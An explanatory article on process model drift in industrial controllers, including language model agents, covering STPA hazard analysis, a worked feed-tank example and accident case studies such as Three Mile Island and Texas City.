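# Process model drift when language model agents supervise industrial control

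## What is a controller's process model, and how does it drift?

Process model drift occurs when a gap between a controller's model of a process and the process's actual behavior persists or grows while the controller keeps acting. A controller here is anything that issues commands to a process and receives information back, such as a control room operator, a control program or, in recent research prototypes, an agent built on a large language model.

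The idea comes from safety engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traced many accidents to controllers that gave the wrong command because they were mistaken about the system's state. For example, the captain of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* set off wrongly believing that the doors to the car deck were closed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding unsafe commands and their causes before an accident happens, is based on the same idea.

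### The control loop

A hypothetical feed tank at a chemical plant, simplified to keep the arithmetic short, has a cross-section of 10 m² and a height of 8 m. The liquid level is 4.0 m. Feed flows in at 60 m³/h and out at 40 m³/h, so the tank gains 20 m³ an hour and the level rises by 2 m an hour. One transmitter measures the level, and each flow has its own meter. A high-level switch at 7 m works independently of the transmitter. A language model agent sets the inflow every five minutes.

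The parts of this system form a control loop. The controlled process is the tank with the liquid in it. The transmitter and the meters are sensors, and the readings they send to the controller are feedback. The controller applies a control algorithm, which is any rule or procedure that turns information into a decision, and issues a command, such as an inflow of 50 m³/h. The valve on the feed line is the actuator, which carries out the command. The level responds, the readings change, and the loop repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop in similar terms and adds the setpoint, the target value that the controller steers towards.

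Leveson adds a process model to the loop, which is the information about the tank that the controller acts on. She gives four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A thermostat's model can be tiny, containing the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how the temperature changes. Air traffic control needs a very large one. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call it a mental model. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, describe process models as a controller's "internal beliefs". The word "beliefs" can be applied to a thermostat as long as it means only values or rules that the device acts on.

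So a correct algorithm can still produce a wrong command. An inflow of 60 m³/h is reasonable when the tank level is 4.0 m, but at 7.5 m the tank would overflow in fifteen minutes.

### The layers of a plant, and what it means to supervise

Most plants have several nested control loops, where one loop supplies the setpoint for another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. Engineers commonly sort the equipment by the Purdue model, which numbers its levels from 0, at the pipework, to 5, in the corporate network. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. The guidance also lists process model drift as a risk.

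| Purdue level | What sits there | At the feed tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level transmitter, two flow meters, feed valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | A controller that moves the valve until the inflow matches its setpoint |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The screen that shows 4.0 m and accepts a new inflow setpoint |
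| 3 | Site-wide supervision: data historians, manufacturing execution systems | The stored record of levels and flows |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Orders, purchasing, reports |

Level 2 has two main kinds of system. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system runs equipment scattered over a wide area, such as a power grid or a pipeline, from a control centre. The centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. A DCS (distributed control system) runs a single site, such as a refinery. Its supervisory controller sends setpoints to the local controllers and requests data from them. A safety instrumented system is often separate from these systems, with its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit.

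In such a hierarchy, a supervisor acts on the process largely through other controllers. NIST's glossary likewise defines supervisory control as using one controller's output as another's input. The agent at the feed tank only writes a number, which the local controller uses to move the valve.

A supervising agent might only monitor the tank and raise an alert, or it might advise an operator to cut the feed. It might also change setpoints itself, as this one does, or switch equipment, for instance by stopping a pump. A wrong process model makes all four unreliable. When the agent only monitors or advises, a person still decides whether to act, but that helps only if the person has some other way of knowing the level.

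### Where a language model agent fits

A language model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, reads data, calls software tools and issues recommendations or commands. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes how such an agent works. Software combines a prompt template, which defines how the agent should behave, with a description of the task and the current situation. The model responds with text, which other software converts into something a machine can execute, such as a command line. In Xia's design, a digital twin, a software counterpart of the plant that stays synchronised with it, supplies the readings and turns the agent's output into operations.

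The agent's only contact with the plant is therefore through that input. Leveson and Thomas mention that operators in some plants can walk up to a valve and watch it open. The agent at the feed tank must build its process model from a line giving the level as 4.0 m, any earlier readings and notes still in its input, and what the model learned about tanks in general during training. Xia lists the dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation of the design, along with a continued need for people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

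CISA places large language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant network, and says levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive machine learning. Research prototypes operate at lower levels. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant control, reviews systems in which the model picks the control action directly. In one, agents regulated temperature by monitoring sensor readings and adjusting actuator settings in real time. In another, the model sits above an existing automation hierarchy, receives event streams from a production line as text, and generates control or scheduling actions. The feed-tank agent belongs at level 2, above a local controller, which is lower than CISA's typical case and higher than the most direct of the prototypes.

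### Three kinds of belief

Leveson holds that the process model of any controller, human or automated, must contain the current values of the system variables, the relationships that should hold among them, and the ways the process can change state. To trace drift, it helps to sort these contents by what would correct them, into beliefs about the present state, how the process responds, and whether past commands took effect.

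A controller bases its beliefs about the present state on feedback, which gives it measured values rather than true ones. Leveson cites a principle of system theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. A transmitter can stick, or a message can arrive late. A restart can also leave the controller with default values that don't fit the current state. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground, although pilots can reboot it in the air.

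A controller's beliefs about how the process responds can be wrong even when every reading is right. Suppose the agent has the tank's area as 20 m² because someone copied the figure from a larger tank next door. It expects the level to rise by 1 m an hour and the tank to overflow in four hours, but the tank will overflow in two. Each new reading corrects the agent's figure for the level, but its forecast of the rise stays just as wrong unless it compares what it predicted with what happened.

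The process model also includes beliefs about past commands, which can be wrong. For example, the agent may order the inflow down to 40 m³/h and note that the level will now hold steady, when the valve has jammed and 60 m³/h keeps coming in. Leveson and Thomas find that both software and human controllers can issue a command, assume that the equipment carried it out, and update their process models to match. In one of their cases, a maintenance worker on a military aircraft engaged a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but it stayed open for several hours. When the worker released the interlock, the old command took effect and the door killed the worker.

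Leveson and Thomas observe that designers can check an ordinary control algorithm for this mistake, but that it is harder to rule out in a human mind. A language model agent fits neither case well. It is software, but no engineer wrote the procedure by which it revises its process model of the tank, so designers have no written procedure to inspect line by line.

An error in any of these beliefs counts as drift only if it persists or grows after the next reading. Every controller's beliefs lag slightly behind the process, because actuators respond late, processes take time to react and sensors report at intervals. The level in the tank rises by about 17 cm between two of the agent's decisions, so an agent that relies on the last reading will underestimate the level by about 17 cm by the time the next one arrives. The new reading corrects that error, and designers can allow for a lag of this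 size.

### Model drift and failed components

Process model drift differs from what machine learning engineers call "model drift", which is a decline in a trained model's accuracy across many predictions. CISA says this decline may happen over time as the model receives data that its training data did not represent, and that changes to the production process can have the same effect. Process model drift is a growing mismatch between one controller's picture of a plant and the plant's actual state at a particular time. It can develop within half an hour, even if the agent's underlying language model is exactly as accurate as it was on the day of installation.

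The one can still cause the other. If the plant swaps the tank for a narrower one, a predictor trained on the old tank will mislead any controller that relies on it about how fast the level moves. (State drift, a term from research on language model agents, is a closer relative of process model drift.)

Drift is also different from component failure. If a level transmitter sticks, the transmitter has failed, and drift is the error that follows in the controller's process model. A transmitter that fails but flags its reading as bad need not cause drift, because the controller can correctly treat the level as unknown.

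Drift can also occur when every component is working. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs, its landing sensors produced a false signal. Leveson and Thomas stress that this behaviour was expected but had been left out of the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 m above the surface. Inspecting each part for a fault would not have revealed the cause.

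### Two hours at the feed tank

Now let the level transmitter stick at 4.0 m. The agent has set the inflow above the outflow to build up some stock, and the plan is to cut it back once the level has risen. The reading that should prompt the cut never comes. With *t* as the number of hours since the transmitter stuck, the true level in metres is

*h*(*t*) = 4.0 + (60 − 40)/10 × *t* = 4.0 + 2*t*

The level in the agent's process model stays at 4.0 m, so the gap is 2*t*.

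| Time since the transmitter stuck | True level | Level the agent believes | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 min | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| 30 min | 5.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 90 min (high-level switch point) | 7.0 m | 4.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 120 min (overflow) | 8.0 m | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |

After half an hour, the agent has made six decisions based on a figure that is up to a metre too low. The liquid reaches the switch after 90 minutes, and if nothing responds to the switch, the tank overflows after two hours.

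Those times assume that the agent leaves the inflow alone, but it may well increase it, because a level that appears not to rise looks like a reason to add feed. If the agent raises the inflow to 80 m³/h at the half-hour mark, the level climbs at 4 m an hour, reaching the switch after 60 minutes and the rim after 75. The agent's wrong belief about the level thus leads to a command that makes the belief more wrong.

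Both flow meters read correctly the whole time. With 60 m³/h coming in and 40 m³/h going out, the tank's level cannot stay at 4.0 m, so the agent has evidence against the stuck reading available at every decision.

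## How does STPA trace an accident to a wrong belief?

STPA starts from an accident that engineers want to prevent, such as an overflow at the feed tank, and works backwards. Analysts identify the commands that would cause the accident, then work out what the controller would have to believe to give one of them, and finally how it could have come to believe that. They can do this before the plant exists, and they don't have to assume that any part breaks.

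### STAMP, the theory behind the method

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control. Most older safety methods treat an accident as a chain of events. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a pressurised tank, corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers who see accidents this way try to break the chain, for instance by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank.

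In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as keeping toxic material inside a plant or keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Controllers, who include managers and regulators as well as pilots and software, enforce these constraints. An accident happens when their control is inadequate, for example because a part breaks or a controller acts on a false belief.

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, objected that event chains make feedback hard to represent because their causes run only one way. The feed tank involved this kind of feedback, since the wrong level led to a command that made the error in the level larger. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of workshop slides, adds that event chains also leave out reasoning and beliefs, so they show what happened but not why a person or a program decided on it.

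STAMP itself is not a procedure. Engineers apply it through STPA and through CAST, a method for investigating accidents that have already happened.

### The four steps, applied to aircraft brakes

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the method with the wheel brakes of an airliner. A computer, the Brake System Control Unit, pulses the brakes when the wheels skid. It also has an autobrake function, which applies the brakes after touchdown if the pilots have armed it.

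The analysts begin by defining losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it, such as an aircraft slowing down too little after landing. Designers must be able to influence a hazard, so a plant's release of toxic material can be one, but the wind that carries the material towards a town can't. Leveson and Thomas rule out "brake failure" as a hazard because it is only one possible cause of the aircraft slowing too little, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook the others.

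Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and what passes between them. Commands run down from the pilots to the brake computer and from the computer to the brakes, and feedback runs up. For each of a controller's responsibilities, the analysts write down what information the controller needs and which feedback could supply it. To brake on landing, for instance, the computer needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that sense weight on the wheels could provide. The analysts can therefore spot a belief that no feedback supports early on, sometimes before anyone has chosen a sensor.

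In the third step, the analysts search the commands in the diagram for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The brake examples below come from the handbook, and each has a parallel in the feed tank.

| Type | Aircraft brakes | Feed tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the pilots have armed it | No cut in the inflow when the level is above 7 m |
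| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | An increase in the inflow when the level is above 7 m |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake brakes too long after touchdown | A cut in the inflow that comes after the level has reached 8 m |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | A cut in the inflow that ends while the level is still above 7 m |

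Every entry must state the context that makes the control action unsafe. The computer is supposed to brake, but braking during a normal takeoff is dangerous. The analysts record an unsafe control action even if the design already has a safeguard against it, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work. They can rewrite an entry as a requirement, such as "autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff."

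The last step is to build loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe command would not take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action. The controller may break down or lose power, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may send it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong.

### Four routes to a flawed process model

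When the process model is wrong, the analysts go one step further back and look for how it became wrong. The handbook lists four routes:

- The controller receives wrong feedback.
- The controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never.
- The feedback that the controller needs does not exist.

The controller received wrong feedback from the stuck transmitter at the feed tank and ignored what the correct readings from the two flow meters there implied. A controller may ignore feedback because it is busy with another task, or because its process model has no condition that the information would update. If feedback never arrives, the controller may fall back on a default value, which makes the missing feedback hard to notice.

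In the handbook's main example, the unsafe control action is that autobrake does not brake during the landing roll. The analysts look for a belief that would make this a sensible decision, such as that the aircraft has already stopped. They then look for feedback that could produce the belief. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed signal may momentarily read zero, as it does when a wheel locks and the aircraft slides on. The reading is accurate, but the brake computer mistakes the wheel's speed for the aircraft's. It withholds the brakes, and the aircraft slows down too little.

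A different belief, that the aircraft is still in the air, would lead to the same missing command. Leveson and Thomas first write this scenario only as far as the touchdown signal failing to arrive, and they mark it as unfinished, because nobody can prevent missing feedback without knowing why it is missing. Their finished version lists several reasons. On a wet runway the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly, filtering may delay the speed signal, or a crosswind landing may make the air and ground indications conflict. The wheel-speed sensors or the switches may also fail, but the other causes need no broken part. (In a real case in Moscow in 2012, an airliner's thrust reversers would not deploy after a soft touchdown, because the weight-on-wheels switches had not activated.)

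### Why the actual state comes before the belief

Leveson and Thomas require the context of an unsafe control action to describe the true state of the process, not what the controller believes. For example, an unsafe control action could be "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff." The autobrake's incorrect belief that the aircraft is landing belongs in the loss scenario, because it is a cause of that action.

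An analysis that mixes an unsafe action with the false belief behind it can miss accidents. Braking during takeoff is just as dangerous if the cause is an electrical fault or a flaw in the control algorithm, and an entry that mentions only the false belief leaves those causes unexamined. The entry also produces a poor requirement, because a controller can't tell its false beliefs from its true ones and so can't follow a rule against braking when its belief is false. Engineers can test whether autobrake ever brakes during takeoff, and they can build a separate device to prevent it.

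A false belief is not always dangerous. If the feed tank's controller believes that the level is 4.0 m when it is really 4.5 m, it can leave the inflow at 60 m³/h for more than an hour before the level reaches the switch at 7 m. If the level is near the rim, the same command soon makes the tank overflow, whatever the controller believes. Analysts who record the true state and the belief separately can see how far apart they are and whether the difference matters for a given command.

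### How other methods treat a healthy controller with a false belief

A variation on the feed tank makes it possible to compare STPA with the older methods. Suppose that the transmitter works out the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and that technicians calibrated it for a liquid as dense as water. The plant then switches to a liquid that is 20% lighter. The pressure under a given depth falls by a fifth, so

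reported level = 0.8 × true level

When the liquid reaches 7 m, the controller reads 5.6 m. At the 8 m rim it reads 6.4 m. If it is set to cut the feed at 7 m, it will never do so. The transmitter, the valve and the controller all work as designed.

| Method | What it takes as its unit | What happens to the false belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | One component and one way it can fail | The transmitter has not failed, so the case has no row of its own. A row for "transmitter reads low" would lead to the same overflow, but probably with a faulty instrument as the cause. |
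| Fault tree analysis | An unwanted event and the combinations of lower-level events that cause it | It appears only if an analyst adds it as an event. |
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A deviation from what the designers intended, found with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" | "More level" brings up the overflow at once. The team must make the connection to the liquid's density and the transmitter itself. |
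| Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) | One cause paired with one consequence, and the independent safeguards between them | It disappears into an overall frequency for failures of level control. |
| STPA | A command in a context | It is a cause of the command "no cut in the inflow above 7 m", and the analyst then has to explain it. |

The two methods that produce numbers show most clearly what happens to such a case. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, explain that a fault tree connects basic events, usually component failures, through AND and OR gates. A combination of basic events that produces the top event is a cut set. For the feed tank, let A be a stuck transmitter, B a feed valve jammed open, and C a high-level switch that fails to stop the feed. Then

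overflow = (A or B) and C

and the cut sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. If the events are independent and rare, the probability is roughly (P(A) + P(B)) × P(C). With invented figures of 5% and 3% a year for A and B, and 1% for C, this comes to 0.0008 a year, or one overflow in 1,250 years. The lighter liquid involves neither A nor B, so the figure stays the same after the plant changes liquids, although level control now fails every time the tank fills. An analyst could add a fourth event, "controller keeps feeding above 7 m", but would still have to explain it and find a probability for it.

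A layers-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the cause by the chance that each safeguard fails. If level control fails once in ten years and the switch fails once in a hundred demands, the tank overflows once in a thousand years. The method correctly assumes that the switch works regardless of what the controller believes. But an analyst must not also count the controller as a safeguard against its own error, for instance by assuming that it will respond sensibly to an alarm.

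Stoll (2020) explains in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* that traditional methods assume accidents result from combinations of independent random failures. This assumption holds only if the design poses no hazard when every component works as intended. The feed tank with the lighter liquid does not meet that condition. STPA does not require it, but analysts using STPA would still need to know that density affects the reading.

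### What the comparative studies found

The most informative trial comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation whose members include nuclear utilities. EPRI tried six methods because its members had said that traditional failure analysis worked less well than they wanted on digital controls. Its team described the results to reactor safety advisers at a meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

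One test concerned a steam turbine that drives an emergency cooling pump. At a real plant, the turbine had shut itself off all two or three times the operators tried to start it. The steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). To protect the turbine, the software would cut off the steam if the speed passed 1,000 rpm before an enabling signal arrived. A switch on the steam valve sent that signal only once the valve was 17% open. The turbine could not have reached 1,000 rpm in that time from a standstill, but it did because it was already turning.

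The operators and the software were both controllers with incomplete information. The operators did not know that the turbine was turning, because the control room had no display of its speed. The software had the right speed, but the signal that someone wanted the turbine to run reached it too late. In the handbook's terms, the operators' feedback was missing and the software's was late.

Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas, then a researcher in Leveson's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and to Blandine Antoine, also at MIT, without telling them about the event. Three days later they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, including the late signal. Geddes told the advisers that neither an FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the cause.

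This is good evidence that STPA can find a real problem from design information alone. It is weaker evidence that other methods can't, because Geddes described no other team that had tried them blind on the same diagram. The people who found the cause were specialists in STPA, and the test covered a single event. EPRI's written example covers only one of the system's four commands. One of the advisers, Dennis Bley, disputed the claim that everything in the event had worked as designed, since the steam valve had leaked. Thomas replied that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was how the software behaved when one did.

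In a second EPRI example, the older methods did well. A plant had shut down after losing too many of the pumps that circulate its cooling water. A technician replacing a failed communication module had dropped a screw, which shorted the circuit board behind the module and disabled a second module. EPRI's fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components could stop enough pumps to shut down the plant. A HAZOP, with a facilitator from Rolls-Royce, found that a failure of the circuit board could disable both modules. The team's FMEA had missed this, although the analysts had about thirty years' experience. Unlike the MIT researchers, the HAZOP team already knew what had happened. The event also began with broken hardware, which these methods handle better than a false belief.

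EPRI concluded that no single method was likely to be both complete and affordable, and it advised engineers to combine methods. Williams and Clark, at Sandia National Laboratories, later developed one such combination, HAZCADS, with EPRI sponsorship. It adds the unsafe control actions from STPA to a fault tree as extra events. They tried it on a made-up but representative system that feeds water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, and the combined one had 256. Of the 220 new cut sets, 120 mixed unsafe control actions with hardware failures, and 100 contained only unsafe control actions.

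Those 100 cut sets are combinations in which no hardware component has to fail, and the ordinary tree contained none of them. But they are theoretical possibilities rather than confirmed flaws, and having 256 cut sets does not make the system seven times as dangerous. HAZCADS also leaves the inserted events undeveloped until someone analyses their causes, so a false belief behind such an event would not appear in the tree.

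The most sceptical result comes from Koivisto (2025). *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applied the method to the backup cooling of a spent fuel pool at the existing Loviisa plant in Finland, and found little benefit for the added analysis time. STPA identified all 40 failure modes in the plant's FMEA, which covered 27 components, and all four operator errors in its risk model. It also described the human errors in more detail. In one scenario, a field operator connected the pump to an empty tank because of wrong instructions or a wrong picture of the situation. The plant's risk model used a single probability for both failing to recognise the need for the system and failing to operate it.

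That system has hand-operated valves, a manually started pump and no automated control, so STPA had little chance to find the software problems its advocates recommend it for. Koivisto's result therefore applies more to simple, well-studied equipment than to digital controls. The nuclear experts Koivisto consulted valued the control diagram most, because it brought information from many documents into one figure.

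Comparisons by the method's developers are more favourable. Leveson compared STPA with a fault tree by the research organisation MITRE for TCAS II, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and judged STPA more comprehensive. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods had found, and many more, at much lower cost. For details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Kim, in slides on subsea systems, cites a trial on a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people spent three months on STPA and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months.

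According to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, research independent of STPA's developers has demonstrated that the method can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. Across these studies, the evidence that STPA finds problems involving software and working components is fairly strong, but the evidence that it saves time is much weaker.

### Objections to STPA, and the replies

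STPA does not produce probabilities. Koivisto notes that it has no built-in way to rank its scenarios, which is a problem at an existing plant, where the owner probably can't fix everything. Leveson and Thomas reply that a failure probability makes sense only for events that occur at random in a stable pattern, and that software and people do not behave this way. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They add that analysts can rank STPA results by the losses those results lead to.

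The reply is persuasive about beliefs. A brake computer that mistakes a locked wheel for a stationary aircraft will do so whenever the same conditions occur, so it has no failure rate in the ordinary sense. Engineers could still estimate how often those conditions arise, for instance by counting landings on wet runways. Ranking by loss is also only a partial answer, because it doesn't distinguish a likely overflow from an unlikely one. Koivisto suggests that a crude risk score for each scenario could help.

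The results also depend on the analyst. Koivisto found that the number of loss scenarios varied greatly with how readily the analyst merged similar causes, so raw counts are a poor basis for comparing methods. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting, the adviser John Stetkar called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and said that a person still had to judge whether each combination was hazardous. Thomas agreed that STPA relies on that judgement, but said the table was only half of the method. He added that STPA gives an experienced engineer more guidance than the empty boxes of a fault tree. His later slides recommend about 40 hours of hands-on training.

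Older methods have the same weakness. Stetkar noticed that a table in EPRI's fault tree example listed three ways for a valve to fail and left out a fourth, in which a closed valve opens by itself. The EPRI team believed the full tree included this failure, but could not explain why the table omitted it.

Stetkar's remark about truth tables also raises the matter of effort. In EPRI's turbine example, the analysts described the software's situation with five variables. Plant conditions and the enabling signal had two possible states each, while valve position, turbine speed and water flow had three each. That makes

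2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108

combinations for one command. EPRI's version of the method checked five kinds of behaviour for each command, which brings the total to 540, and another three-state variable would triple it. Stetkar doubted that anyone would still be paying attention after a few dozen rows. Thomas replied that analysts can merge rows that make no difference, which cut the example table to about seven, and described a nuclear engineer who had worked through 200 rows in two days and found this light work compared with an FMEA of several thousand pages. Stetkar warned that some of the differences lost in merging could matter. Neither this anecdote nor Koivisto's study is a controlled comparison of hours spent, so the claim that STPA costs much less remains unproven.

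The meeting's chairman, Charles Brown, was concerned that the examples all involved continuous control, whereas a reactor's emergency shutdown is a single action that relies on several independent channels. Thomas answered that analysts can use STPA to look for causes that would undermine this independence, ideally while the design can still be changed. At that time, Thomas knew of no nuclear project that had used STPA so early.

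Completeness is the hardest objection to settle because Leveson and Thomas claim a proof for part of the method, calling the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Thomas's slides illustrate this by placing a command on a timeline. The command can fail to come, be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. Thomas told the advisers that HAZOP's guide words came from experience, whereas these categories follow from control theory.

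The argument covers the types of command, but not their causes. Thomas's slides include a diagram of causes, with a note that it is a starting point, not a complete list. The analysis is also limited by what the control structure contains. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If density is missing from the feed tank's diagram and the analysts don't think of it, they can examine all four types of command and all four routes to a false belief and still not discover why the controller reads 5.6 m.

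## What happened when control-room operators had the wrong picture?

Official accident investigators have found that control-room operators held false beliefs of this kind at a nuclear plant, three refineries, a fuel depot, a power company and an oil pipeline. In most of these accidents, the operators' commands would have been reasonable if the plant had been in the state they thought it was in.

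### Three Mile Island, 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a nuclear reactor cooled by water kept under enough pressure to prevent boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, normally about half water and half steam, maintained that pressure. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded. As designed, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), it let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

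The operators concluded that the valve had shut because a light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding it open was off. But the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position. The operators' process model was flawed because feedback on that position was never designed in, which is one of four causes of such flaws, along with feedback that is wrong, misread or missing.

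The operators also misread an instrument that was working. They had no gauge for the amount of water around the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which normally rises when the system gains water. But a hole at the top of the pressuriser let the pressure fall so far that water in the reactor began to boil about five and a half minutes into the accident. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the core was losing coolant.

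That reading led to the most damaging command. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Within a few minutes Edward Frederick, one of the operators, had shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made the injection seem excessive. The crew also began draining water from the system. The commission concluded that the stuck valve would have caused only a minor incident if the operators had left the pumps alone.

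Other instruments also indicated the leak. Under a written procedure, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the relief valve meant that the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, was used to readings of around 200°F. He attributed the higher temperature to leftover heat from the relief valve's brief opening. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, and over the next few minutes the temperature and pressure in the building rose. The operators turned on the building's fans and cooling equipment but did not recognise that the reactor was leaking.

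At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. They did not restore full water injection for almost another hour, and by 6:48 up to two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. Early that afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded in the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud, and one recalled that they thought it was a ventilation damper slamming shut.

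### Texas City, 2005

A level gauge misled operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, as they restarted a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower after maintenance. The gauge covered only the bottom 9 feet (2.7 m). The account that follows comes from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

During the night, one crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99% of its range. The true level was about 13 feet (4 m), above the gauge's range. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, independent one did not. Operators had often overfilled the tower in earlier startups because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated it.

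Shortly before 10 a.m. the day crew resumed the feed, but the valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom of the tower was closed. For more than three hours liquid went in and none came out, while the reading on the level gauge drifted down. The gauge sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, only a change in the liquid's density could change the reading, and the density fell as the furnace heated the liquid. The gauge was also still calibrated for a different liquid. Shortly after 1 p.m. the control board showed a level of just under 8 feet (2.4 m), when the actual level was about 158 feet (48 m).

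The operators believed that the tower had a normal level, so they kept feeding and heating it. At about 12:40, the liquid squeezed the gas at the top and the pressure rose. The operators blamed overheating at the bottom, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups. They vented some gas, turned down the furnace and opened the outlet. Opening the outlet was right, but it came too late and at first made matters worse, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The extra heat made the contents boil and swell, and liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led to the relief valves.

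The relief valves opened and sent the liquid into an old drum with a stack that vented to the open air. Fuel erupted from the stack and caught fire at about 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Wrong feedback mostly explains why the operators misjudged the state of the tower, but they could also have caught the error by comparing the flow in with the flow out. A tower that takes in liquid for three hours and releases none must be filling up. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

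### The blackout of August 2003

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any sign that it had failed. Operators saw no new alarms on their screens, just as they would have on a day when nothing was wrong.

At about 14:30 a neighbouring utility called about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm for it and treated the report as mistaken or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and shut off. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Computer staff restarted the alarm servers at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that alarms were arriving again. The operators continued to believe the grid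 was healthy until about 15:45, after a series of worried calls from outside.

A second controller, the regional coordinator MISO, might have warned them earlier. MISO used a state estimator, software that works out the most likely condition of a grid from many measurements. Shortly after noon the estimator stopped giving a usable answer because its data did not show that a line had gone out of service. An analyst turned off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on. By the time a colleague noticed, the loss of another line had made the data wrong again. The estimator was of little use for most of the afternoon.

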